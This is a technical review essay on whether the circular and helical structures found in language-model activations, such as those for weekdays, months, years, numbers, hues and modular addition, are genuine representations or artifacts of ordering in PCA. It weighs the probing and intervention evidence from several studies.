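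Engels and colleagues define a two-dimensional feature as irreducible if no rotation splits it into two independent coordinates, or into parts that are never active together. By this definition, a circle is irreducible and a shapeless cloud is not, but a random walk's arch is irreducible too. On the arch, PC2 is a function of PC1, and the two coordinates remain dependent under any rotation.

A century has a first year and a last year, so the circle may be an open curve that bends because similarity fades quickly as years get further apart. Measuring the distance between 1900 and 1999 in the full space would test this. Engels and colleagues intervened on weekdays and months, not years. The order of the years is enough to explain the plot, and whether GPT-2 uses the curve is unknown.

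In earlier work cited by Engels and colleagues, Hanna and others found that the numbers from 0 to 100 formed a U shape in one kind of prompt. They reported that the shape wasn't causal, meaning that the network didn't use it.

### Testing a list of shapes

A researcher can test which of several shapes fits the activations best instead of looking at a PCA plot. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, chose seven shapes, including a line, a semicircle, a circle and a set of separate clusters. Each shape specifies how far apart two items should be. The method finds the linear projection of the activations into three dimensions that best reproduces those distances, then measures the error on items not used to find the projection.

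To test years, the prompts described three people, each born on the day of a different event between 1900 and 2000, such as the day Pius X became Pope, and asked who was oldest. A semicircle fitted the years best in all five instruction-tuned models. The best-fitting shape was different in each of the three models without instruction tuning, and these models answered at most 8% of the questions correctly.

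The ordering curve can also be a semicircle. On a semicircle of radius 1, two items separated by a fraction $\delta$ of the whole range are $2\sin(\pi\delta/2)$ apart, so items half the range apart are at 71% of the maximum distance. The percentage is the same for a staircase, where distance grows with the square root of separation.

The winning shape may not even be a reliable guide to whether an ordering is open or closed, because linear projections of a staircase are very flexible. Let $x$ run from 0 to 1 along a long staircase, whose components are $\cos\pi kx$. PC2 is exactly the cosine that a circle needs. The matching sine can be approximated as

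$$\sin2\pi x\approx0.85\cos\pi x-0.51\cos3\pi x,$$

which captures 98% of its variance using only PC1 and PC3. The first three components of an open staircase therefore project onto a circle with about 1% of the variance missing. Its ends remain apart by about a third of the diameter, but a score averaged over all pairs of items barely registers the gap. The same three components reproduce a line or a semicircle equally well.

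This may be one reason Tiblias and colleagues found that several shapes often scored almost the same. They chose among the shapes by repeated resampling, and a control with shuffled labels gave much worse fits. But a curve that only reflects order would pass this control too. A better control would fit the seven shapes to simulated activations that have an order but no special shape.

For durations from one day to four years, a logarithmic line fitted best in every model, so the steps from days to weeks and from months to years were roughly equal. Tiblias and colleagues caution that their labels were also spaced logarithmically. The result would be the same if the models only placed the listed durations in order at equal intervals.

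Their interventions used dates and times of day, not years. Adding noise to a two-dimensional space found by the method reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, while adding noise to random spaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The model evidently needs information in that small space, but noise would disrupt any arrangement of points there, so the result doesn't show whether the model relies on a circle.

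Tiblias and colleagues also report that, among the three models that performed above chance, better-fitting shapes went with higher accuracy across tasks (rank correlation 0.51). The pattern was closer to the reverse in the task about years, where Llama-3.1-70B had the best-fitting semicircle but answered 18% of the questions correctly, while the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model had a worse fit and answered 58% correctly.

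### Brackets, indentation and tables

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, asked whether other ordered variables form curves like the one for line length. They studied five in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B: the depth of nested brackets, the indentation of Python code, the row and the column of a table cell, and the order of magnitude of a number. As with line length, they averaged the activations for each value and ran PCA on the averages.

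They call a variable's curve one-dimensional if PC1 accounts for more than 90% of the variance. The table compares their results with those for a curve that has the same number of values and whose steps are equal in length and perpendicular to each other.

| Variable | Values | PC1, perpendicular steps | PC1, measured | Components for 90%, perpendicular steps | Components for 90%, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
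| Bracket depth | 11 | 62% | over 90% | 5 | 1 |
| Table column | 9 | 62% | over 90% | 4 | 1 |
| Table row | 15 | 61% | varies by model | 5 | 1–4 |
| Indentation | 6 | 64% | 47–54% | 4 | 2–3 |
| Number magnitude | 9 | 62% | 40–62% | 4 | 4–5 |

A PC1 share above 90% means that the averages lie almost on a straight line, or that one of them is far from the rest, so it doesn't indicate a curve. The second explanation fits bracket depth. Bassi and Tomar report that in the smaller Gemma model, depth 0 has its own direction, while depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical. PC1 then separates text outside brackets from text inside them and gives little information about depth.

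Bassi and Tomar conclude that number magnitude has no coherent curve, partly because it needs four or five components. But a perfect ordering curve with nine values would also need four. Their better argument is that the plotted averages show no clear progression, and that none of the most responsive dictionary features rises or falls steadily with magnitude.

In Qwen3-4B, PC1 explains at least 95% of the variance in some layer for brackets, indentation, table rows and number magnitude. This happens even for the variable without a visible order, so the more likely cause is a single direction of very large variance unrelated to the ordering.

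Bassi and Tomar replaced a token's coordinates in the leading three components with those of a token with a different value. A probe that reads the variable then failed much more often. For indentation in the larger Gemma model, its accuracy fell by 67 percentage points from 95%, while replacing random directions changed it by about 0.1 points. Most of this drop is guaranteed, because the components are the directions in which the averages for different values differ most, and the probe depends on those differences. Bassi and Tomar say that the test shows where the information is concentrated, not whether the model's output depends on it.

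The curves for these variables have little special shape that could be dismissed as an effect of order. Indentation comes closest to the expected arch. The claim that the models use any of the curves still has to be tested on their output.

### Beliefs about an average

A curve can also represent what a model infers from its prompt. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama 3.2 model long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one matched the distribution well. The researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50 and kept the standard deviation at 100. In a PCA plot of the activations, the nine means formed a smooth curve. Varying the standard deviation gave a second curve, roughly at right angles to the first.

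Sarfati and colleagues then trained probes to recognise each mean. Neighbouring means had similar probe vectors, and a probe trained to tell 300 from 350 worked less well the further along the pair was. They correctly took this as a sign of curvature, but any ordering curve has it. On a staircase, the step from 300 to 350 is perpendicular to every later step, so a probe for one step doesn't work on the others.

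An independent reproduction recovered both curves, but the similarity between real probe vectors and ones interpolated from their neighbours was much lower than in the paper, even with the original code. The number of dimensions the probes occupied dropped at the last layer with one training algorithm but not with another, so the shape of a set of probe vectors depends partly on the training method.

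Sarfati and colleagues also tested steering, which means changing activations to change the output. To move a prediction from 300 towards 700, they added a multiple of the difference between the average activations for the two. Halfway along this straight line, the predicted mean was 500, but the distribution was far too wide. When they followed the curve instead, the width stayed close to 100.

The straight route leaves the region of normal activations because the path bends. In a long staircase, the midpoint between the two ends lies half the end-to-end distance from the middle of the path. The curved route's success is less surprising, because it passes through the averages for real prompts, where the model gives its usual outputs.

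For this task, however, order doesn't force the path to bend. If the model's outputs were exactly normal, the log probability of a number $y$ would be

$$-\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}=\frac{\mu y}{\sigma^2}-\frac{y^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac{\mu^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

and the last term, which is the same for every $y$, has no effect on the distribution. The rest changes linearly with the mean $\mu$. Averaging the log probabilities for means of 300 and 700 gives exactly the distribution with mean 500 and the same width. The last layer's activations determine the log probabilities almost linearly, apart from a rescaling, so a model with perfect outputs could have kept all nine means on a straight line.

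The widening shows that Llama's log probabilities don't follow this formula everywhere. A plausible reason is that very unlikely numbers all get similarly low values. That would be another case of saturation, the condition that bends an ecological gradient.

### Proton numbers and binding energy

*From Neurons to Neutrons* considers phantom oscillations before interpreting its plots. The data covered 3,363 atomic nuclei, and the network learned a list of values for each proton number and each neutron number. In the first three principal components, the proton numbers formed a helix.

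Their first argument against an artifact is that the network recovered most of its accuracy when they set all but a few leading components to zero. This shows that the components matter, but not that the helix is more than an ordering curve. A network that needs the order of the proton numbers would also lose little accuracy if its smoothest components survived.

The split between even and odd proton numbers is better evidence because smoothness doesn't predict it. It also matches the physics, since protons and neutrons form pairs and nuclei with even numbers of them are more stable.

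Comparing training targets gives even stronger evidence. The same network, with the same inputs, produced a helix only when trained to predict binding energy, the energy needed to take a nucleus apart. Training on the energy needed to remove single particles gave the clearest split between even and odd, and several targets gave a partial ordering. If the order of the proton numbers were enough to make a helix, every target that produced the order should have produced the helix. The helix could still be an ordering curve, because different targets may make similarity fade at different rates and so bend the same order differently.

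In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, the team also fitted a helix to the part of the plot that looked most like one, changed its dimensions and passed the result through the network. Lengthening the helix shifted all the predictions by a constant, much as the volume term does in the standard formula for binding energy. Widening it sharpened the fall in predicted energy on either side of the most stable nuclei, which the team links to the formula's penalty for unequal numbers of protons and neutrons.

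Order explains the steady progress along the axis and perhaps part of the bend, but not the pairing of even numbers, the dependence on the target or the separate effects of length and radius. A remaining weakness is that the team chose by eye which portion to fit. Counting the periods in each component would show whether two components share a frequency, as a helix requires.

### Numbers with a repeating last digit

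Kantamneni and Tegmark argued in 2025 that language models also store ordinary numbers on a helix, with a direction along which size increases steadily and circles for repeating patterns such as the last digit. Gurnee and colleagues summarise this line of work as finding periodic representations that make certain methods of addition possible.

Smoothness does not predict leading components with periods like 10, 5 and 2. For the numbers from 0 to 99 on a staircase, component $k$ goes through $k/2$ periods. A wave with a period of 10 completes ten cycles, so it would be the 20th component, with 0.16% of the variance. A wave with a period of 5 would be the 40th, with 0.04%, and the alternation between even and odd numbers would come last. If any of these waves is among the leading components, the similarity between numbers does not simply fade with distance.

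The repeating digits of the decimal system could produce Fourier periods of 10, 5 and 2 without any circle. Suppose a model stores only a number's last digit, using ten unrelated vectors. Any pattern that depends only on the last digit is a sum of waves with periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2, and here all five are equally strong. A Fourier analysis would find the periods 10, 5 and 2 even though the vector for 3 is no closer to the vector for 4 than to the vector for 8. Engels and colleagues mention work by Gould and others that found features shared by numbers with the same last digit, which would fit either a circle or unrelated vectors. If the digits lie on a circle, the wave with period 10 should be stronger than those with periods 3.33 and 2.5.

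The waves would be useful for addition, as they are for line lengths, because a fixed rotation adds a fixed amount. An experiment could test this by turning the circle with period 10 by three tenths of a turn while the direction for size stays unchanged. This should add 3 to the last digit of the model's answer, wrapping round after 9. A single rotation in one plane would not have this effect if the digits were represented by ten unrelated vectors.

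## Weekdays, months and modular arithmetic as closed curves

Weekdays and months form closed cycles, unlike numbers and years, because Sunday leads back to Monday and December to January. Researchers have found both weekdays and months lying on circles inside language models. PCA produces a circle from any closed ordering in which similarity falls with distance, so the shape alone shows little beyond the order. With so few points, it is also hard to tell whether the ordering is closed. An open ordering in which similarity falls quickly produces a deep horseshoe, and seven points on a deep horseshoe look much like seven points on a circle.

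### Seven days on a horseshoe and on a circle

Suppose that the similarity of two days halves with each day of separation. If the week is open, Monday and Sunday are six days apart and have a similarity of 1/64. If it is closed, they are neighbours and have a similarity of 1/2. Centring the two similarity tables and finding their eigenvectors gives these scores:

| | Open PC1 | Open PC2 | Closed PC1 | Closed PC2 |
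|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | −0.56 | 0.46 | −0.26 | 0.55 |
| Tuesday | −0.60 | 0.16 | −0.59 | 0.13 |
| Wednesday | −0.38 | −0.34 | −0.47 | −0.38 |
| Thursday | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.61 |
| Friday | 0.38 | −0.34 | 0.47 | −0.38 |
| Saturday | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Sunday | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.55 |

Tuesday to Saturday are in almost the same places on both curves. Only Monday and Sunday differ much, so someone glancing at the open plot could easily mistake it for a ring with a wide gap at the top.

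Measuring the angles between neighbouring days, as seen from the centre of the plot, separates the two cases. The middle column is for an open week in the limit where similarity fades as fast as possible:

| | Open, halving each day | Open, shortest reach | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday to Tuesday | 24° | 24° | 51° |
| Tuesday to Wednesday | 57° | 66° | 51° |
| Wednesday to Thursday | 48° | 48° | 51° |
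| Sunday to Monday | 100° | 83° | 51° |

If the week is an open staircase of perpendicular steps, the angle from Sunday to Monday is 129°, compared with 51° on an evenly spaced circle. The angle narrows if similarity fades faster with distance, but with seven points it never gets close to 51°, and the days at each end always crowd together. Even when similarity fades fastest, an open year of twelve months has 76° between December and January and 7° between January and February, whereas a circle has 30° between all neighboring months.

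Distances in the full space provide a second check on whether the curve is open or closed. If similarity halves with each day of separation, then in an open week Sunday is 1.4 times as far from Monday as Tuesday is, while in a closed week Sunday and Tuesday are equally far from Monday. This check weakens when similarity falls off faster, because all the days are then nearly the same distance apart.

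The shares of variance are less useful for telling an open week from a closed one. They are 35% and 23% for the open week and 30% each for the closed one, and noise could hide that difference.

### Weekdays and months in dictionary features

Engels and colleagues found the weekday and month circles without searching for them specifically. They sorted about 25,000 dictionary vectors from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 groups and examined roughly 500 of them by eye. For Mistral 7B, a larger model, they trained their own dictionary of 65,536 vectors on layer 8, got about 2,700 groups and examined about 2,000. In both models, one group showed the weekdays in order around a circle, and another showed the months in the same way.

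The circles appear on PC2 and PC3. PC1 of each group mostly measures how strongly the group is active, so the points form a cone, which looks like a circle when viewed along its axis. Engels and colleagues plotted the components that showed the circle most clearly. This selection is less of a problem than it may seem, because the seven weekdays can go around a circle in 360 different orders and only one is calendar order.

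They ranked the groups automatically by estimating how far each two-dimensional plot is from splitting into independent coordinates, and how much of it lies close to a single line. Among GPT-2's 1,000 groups, weekdays ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th. Years, which have two ends, ranked above months, so the score evidently doesn't distinguish closed orderings from open ones.

Mistral's plots contain two extra points that do bear on the question. Tokens for "winter" fall between December and January, and "weekend" falls between Saturday and Sunday. If the months formed an open list from January to December, nothing would link its two ends. A season that resembles both of them is a sign that the year is closed. (The weekend would be equally informative only if the model's week began on Sunday.)

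They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". There are 49 weekday problems and 144 month problems.

| | Weekdays correct, of 49 | Months correct, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 represents weekdays and months as circles, but at modular arithmetic with them it does no better than guessing, which would get about 7 weekday problems and 12 month problems right. A clean circle is therefore not evidence that a model can do the arithmetic.

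In the other two models, the researchers took the five leading principal components of the activations at the day or month token and trained a probe to map them to a point on a unit circle. To change "Monday" into "Thursday", they moved the activation to Thursday's point on this circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this had almost the same effect on the answer as replacing the whole activation with one from a Thursday prompt. It usually worked better than replacing only the five components.

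The same kind of intervention worked in the plane that the dictionary had found. Its effect was measured as the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one, so a negative number means that the model scored the new answer higher. At layer 8 of Mistral, the difference was −2.01 with the dictionary's plane and −2.58 with a probe trained directly on the activations. At layer 6, the dictionary's plane still gave −2.32, but the layer 8 probe gave 0.03 and no longer worked.

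### Which of these results order could produce

An ordering in which similarity fades with distance can produce the ring in the plot. It can also produce the high irreducibility scores, since even a random walk's arch would pass those tests, and, less obviously, a perfect fit of the circular probe.

If the days from Monday to Sunday lie on an open staircase of perpendicular steps, PC2 is a full period of a cosine, which is one of the two coordinates of a circle. The other coordinate is a sine, which is antisymmetric about Thursday. With seven points, any antisymmetric pattern is a combination of PC1, PC3 and PC5. Some projection of the five leading components therefore places the days exactly on a circle, and a probe trained to find a circle will find it. In real prompts, some of these components may encode other things, such as the number of days to add, but a good probe fit still can't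 show that the representation of the week is closed.

PCA cannot make a model change its answer when two coordinates are moved, so the interventions are good evidence that Mistral and Llama read the day from this plane. They are weaker evidence that the days form a ring, because the swap would work with any arrangement that gives each day a separate point, including a horseshoe. Engels and colleagues tested the ring more directly by placing the activation at positions all over the plane at layer 5 of Mistral and recording the answer each time. They concluded that the model reads the day from the angle.

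The best measurements of whether the weekday curve closes come from *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026). They averaged Llama-3.1-8B's activations for each weekday and found angles of 44° to 60° between neighbouring averages. If the days were evenly spaced along an open curve, two of these angles would be 24° or less and one would be 83° or more. An open curve could produce the measured angles only if its days were unevenly spaced in a way that hid its ends, and there is no reason to expect that.

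Gupta and colleagues also checked whether the shortest round trip through the seven weekday averages, measured in the full space, visits the days in calendar order. It did for every curve they fitted. This rules out seven unrelated points, which would pass by chance one time in 360, but it does not rule out an open curve. Whenever distance grows more and more slowly with the number of days between two points, the shortest round trip takes the six short steps between consecutive days and then one long jump back to the start, so an open ordering passes as easily as a closed one.

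The curve they drew through the averages isn't evidence of a closed loop either, because it is a periodic spline, a smooth curve that has to return to its start. They took the method from the earlier work they were testing.

### Seven places or a continuous ring

Even if the weekdays form a closed ring, the model may not use the points between them, though Engels and colleagues had suggested that it does. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as though the angle tracked the time of day.

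Gupta and colleagues reproduced this shift in Llama with prompts that name an hour and a day, but it was at most 6.3°, about an eighth of the way to the next day. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the point about as much. Almost all of the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the weekday plane.

They then had the model complete sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" while they moved the weekday's activation along the ring. Moving it up to half the distance to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far along the early–late direction, which lies outside the ring, changed the prediction by 1.8 hours one way and 1.1 the other, so the model does represent the hour outside the ring.

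Prompts that leave the day uncertain don't fill the gaps between days either. For prompts like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed near the angle of one day or the other and moved towards the centre, by 21–27% at an even split. The two groups overlapped too much to separate cleanly for neighbouring days, so this result is based on pairs two or three days apart.

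When the researchers swapped all seven weekdays into each excerpt of ordinary web text, they found that the surrounding text mostly shifted the seven points in the same direction. Before they subtracted this common shift, the points seemed to cover the whole plane. Subtracting it reduced the scatter around each day from 0.65 of the ring's radius to 0.23.

Another test measured how strongly a small nudge to an early layer affects a late one. The effect was smallest at the seven days and larger between them. For nudges along the ring, the ratio of the effect between days to the effect at them was 3.7 in Llama-3.1-8B, 6.7 in Mistral 7B and 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. In GPT-2 XL, the difference disappeared for nudges in other directions. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what causes such flat regions and how reliably they mark the activations that real text produces. The train experiment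 is stronger evidence because it tested a specific prediction of the clock interpretation, and the prediction failed.

The weekday ring is probably seven points in a cyclic order, with the circle between them added by whoever draws the curve. This is consistent with the closed-ordering formula, which gives positions only for the items themselves.

### Adding months on a number line

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds months by ordinary addition. To add six months to August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only then converts 14 to February. They had looked for a rotation, because a model that represents months as points on a circle could add six months by rotating half a turn.

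The strongest evidence comes from moving activations between tasks. At layer 18, the researchers took the part of the activation that holds the sum in "6+8=" and inserted it into an unrelated question about months. The model answered "February" about as often as it normally answers month questions correctly. In the other direction, inserting the activation from "six months after August" into a sum made the model output 14, or sometimes 114. The model gave the predicted number in over 60% of these cases, counting answers like 114, and never named a month.

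Months a full year apart stayed distinct in this test. Questions with sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March and would be the same point on a circle of twelve, but they gave different numbers when moved into an addition prompt.

The model's mistakes also fit this account. When the number to add was at most one full cycle, it got 82% of month questions, 92% of weekday questions and 97% of hour questions right. Most of its errors came where the answer had to pass the end of the cycle, although a rotation from December to February is no harder than one from March to May.

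Feucht and colleagues could recover the circle at the input month's token throughout the network. At the last token, where the model produces its answer, they couldn't reliably recover one until layers 22 to 25, although the answer had begun to appear at layer 18. The model did the addition with 28 neurons that it uses for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. These neurons work with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers rather than cycles of 7 or 12.

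The earlier interventions therefore fit both rotation and lookup, because moving a point from Monday to Thursday on the circle changes the day the model starts from, and so the answer, in either case. Engels and colleagues also found a circle for the answer at layer 25 of Mistral, after subtracting what the starting day and the number to add could explain, and took it as a hint that the model adds with angles. In Llama, a circle this late is how the model represents its answer after computing the sum, but nobody has shown that Mistral works the same way.

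### Networks that learn a circle because they add

In small networks trained only on modular addition, by contrast, the order of the numbers can't be the source of the circle. The training data are equations like $1+2=3$ and $4+6=3$ (modulo 7), with each number treated as an arbitrary symbol. Multiplying every number by 3, modulo 7, turns these into $3+6=2$ and $5+4=2$, which are also true. For any prime modulus, multiplying by any non-zero number shuffles the symbols but leaves the set of true equations unchanged, so nothing in the task makes 1 closer to 2 than to 5.

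An ordering effect would put the slowest wave in the leading principal components, with each number next to its successor. In modular arithmetic, all frequencies start out equally good, and training selects one or several of them. If it selects frequency $k$, the number $a$ lies at the angle $2\pi ka/p$ for modulus $p$, and neighbouring points on the circle may represent numbers that are far apart.

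Engels and colleagues trace the account of how such networks calculate to two lines of work, by Nanda and others and by Zhong and others, which distinguish a "clock" from a "pizza". The clock adds the two angles. The other method, which *From Neurons to Neutrons* describes, averages the two points and looks at the slice of the plane in which the average falls. For two numbers at angles $A$ and $B$, the average is

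$$\cos\frac{A-B}{2}\left(\cos\frac{A+B}{2},\;\sin\frac{A+B}{2}\right),$$

so its direction depends on the sum and only its distance from the centre depends on the difference. Modulo 7 with $k=1$, the average for $1+2$ lies at 77° and the average for $4+6$ at 257°, on the same line through the centre but on the other side. The network therefore has to give opposite slices the same answer. When $A$ and $B$ are nearly opposite, the average falls close to the centre, where the slices are thin and mistakes are easy.

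*From Neurons to Neutrons* tests this with an intervention, feeding the network points from a grid covering the whole plane and colouring each by the network's answer, which reveals the slices. An ordering effect would give no reason to expect slices labelled with sums. Ablation supports the same conclusion. Prieto and colleagues found that a modular addition network relied on the directions of its circles much as the network discussed earlier relied on its map of American cities.

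### The colour wheel

Colours are less clearly cyclic than weekdays or months. Ordered by wavelength, they run from red at one end to violet at the other. The colour wheel closes only because people see purples as lying between violet and red. A model trained on text could therefore have learned either an open spectrum or a closed wheel.

*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) studies models that take both images and text, and derives a vector for each of 100 hues spaced evenly around the color wheel. The vectors form a closed curve. This is expected with images, because the first and last hues are almost the same red and the model receives almost the same picture for both. A closed ordering in which similarity falls with distance explains the loop, but not why the greens are crowded together, which the paper attributes to language grouping them under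 one word.

The paper also finds that as hues get further apart, their similarity falls below its background level and then recovers, as it does between character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In both cases, squeezing a local similarity into too few dimensions would produce such ripples. Neither the loop nor the ripples show whether a model uses the angle. To test that, one could move a hue's vector round the curve and check which colour the model then names, as Engels and colleagues did with weekdays.

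The evidence from language models concerns colour space as a whole rather than the hue wheel. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) compares the representations of English colour terms with the colours they refer to in CIELAB, a space designed so that equal distances look equally different to people. It finds some agreement, which is greater in larger models. But one of CIELAB's three dimensions is lightness, so a model could agree with it fairly well by separating dark colours from light ones, without representing a hue wheel. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) also compares the model's distances between colours with perceptual distances, which at least avoids inferring a shape from two components. One could test whether the wheel is closed by taking hues of equal lightness and comparing the distance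 from violet to red with the distances between other neighbouring hues.

Karkada and colleagues list hues among the cyclic concepts that language models represent as circles, and suggest that the statistics of text may explain the circles. Their experiments covered time and places, not colour.

### Is any of these circles a horseshoe?

The weekday circle is not a horseshoe artifact, at least in Llama-3.1-8B, where the measured angles rule out an open sequence of evenly spaced days. The month circle is very probably not one either. December and January are as closely associated in text as other neighbouring months, and the position of the winter months in Mistral's plot is consistent with this, though nobody seems to have published the angles for all twelve months. The circles in modular addition networks are not ordering curves at all.

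Of the published circles, a horseshoe best explains the one for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, because that sequence has two ends, unlike the cycles of weekdays and months. It is still unclear whether a horseshoe explains the circle for colour words in text-only models.
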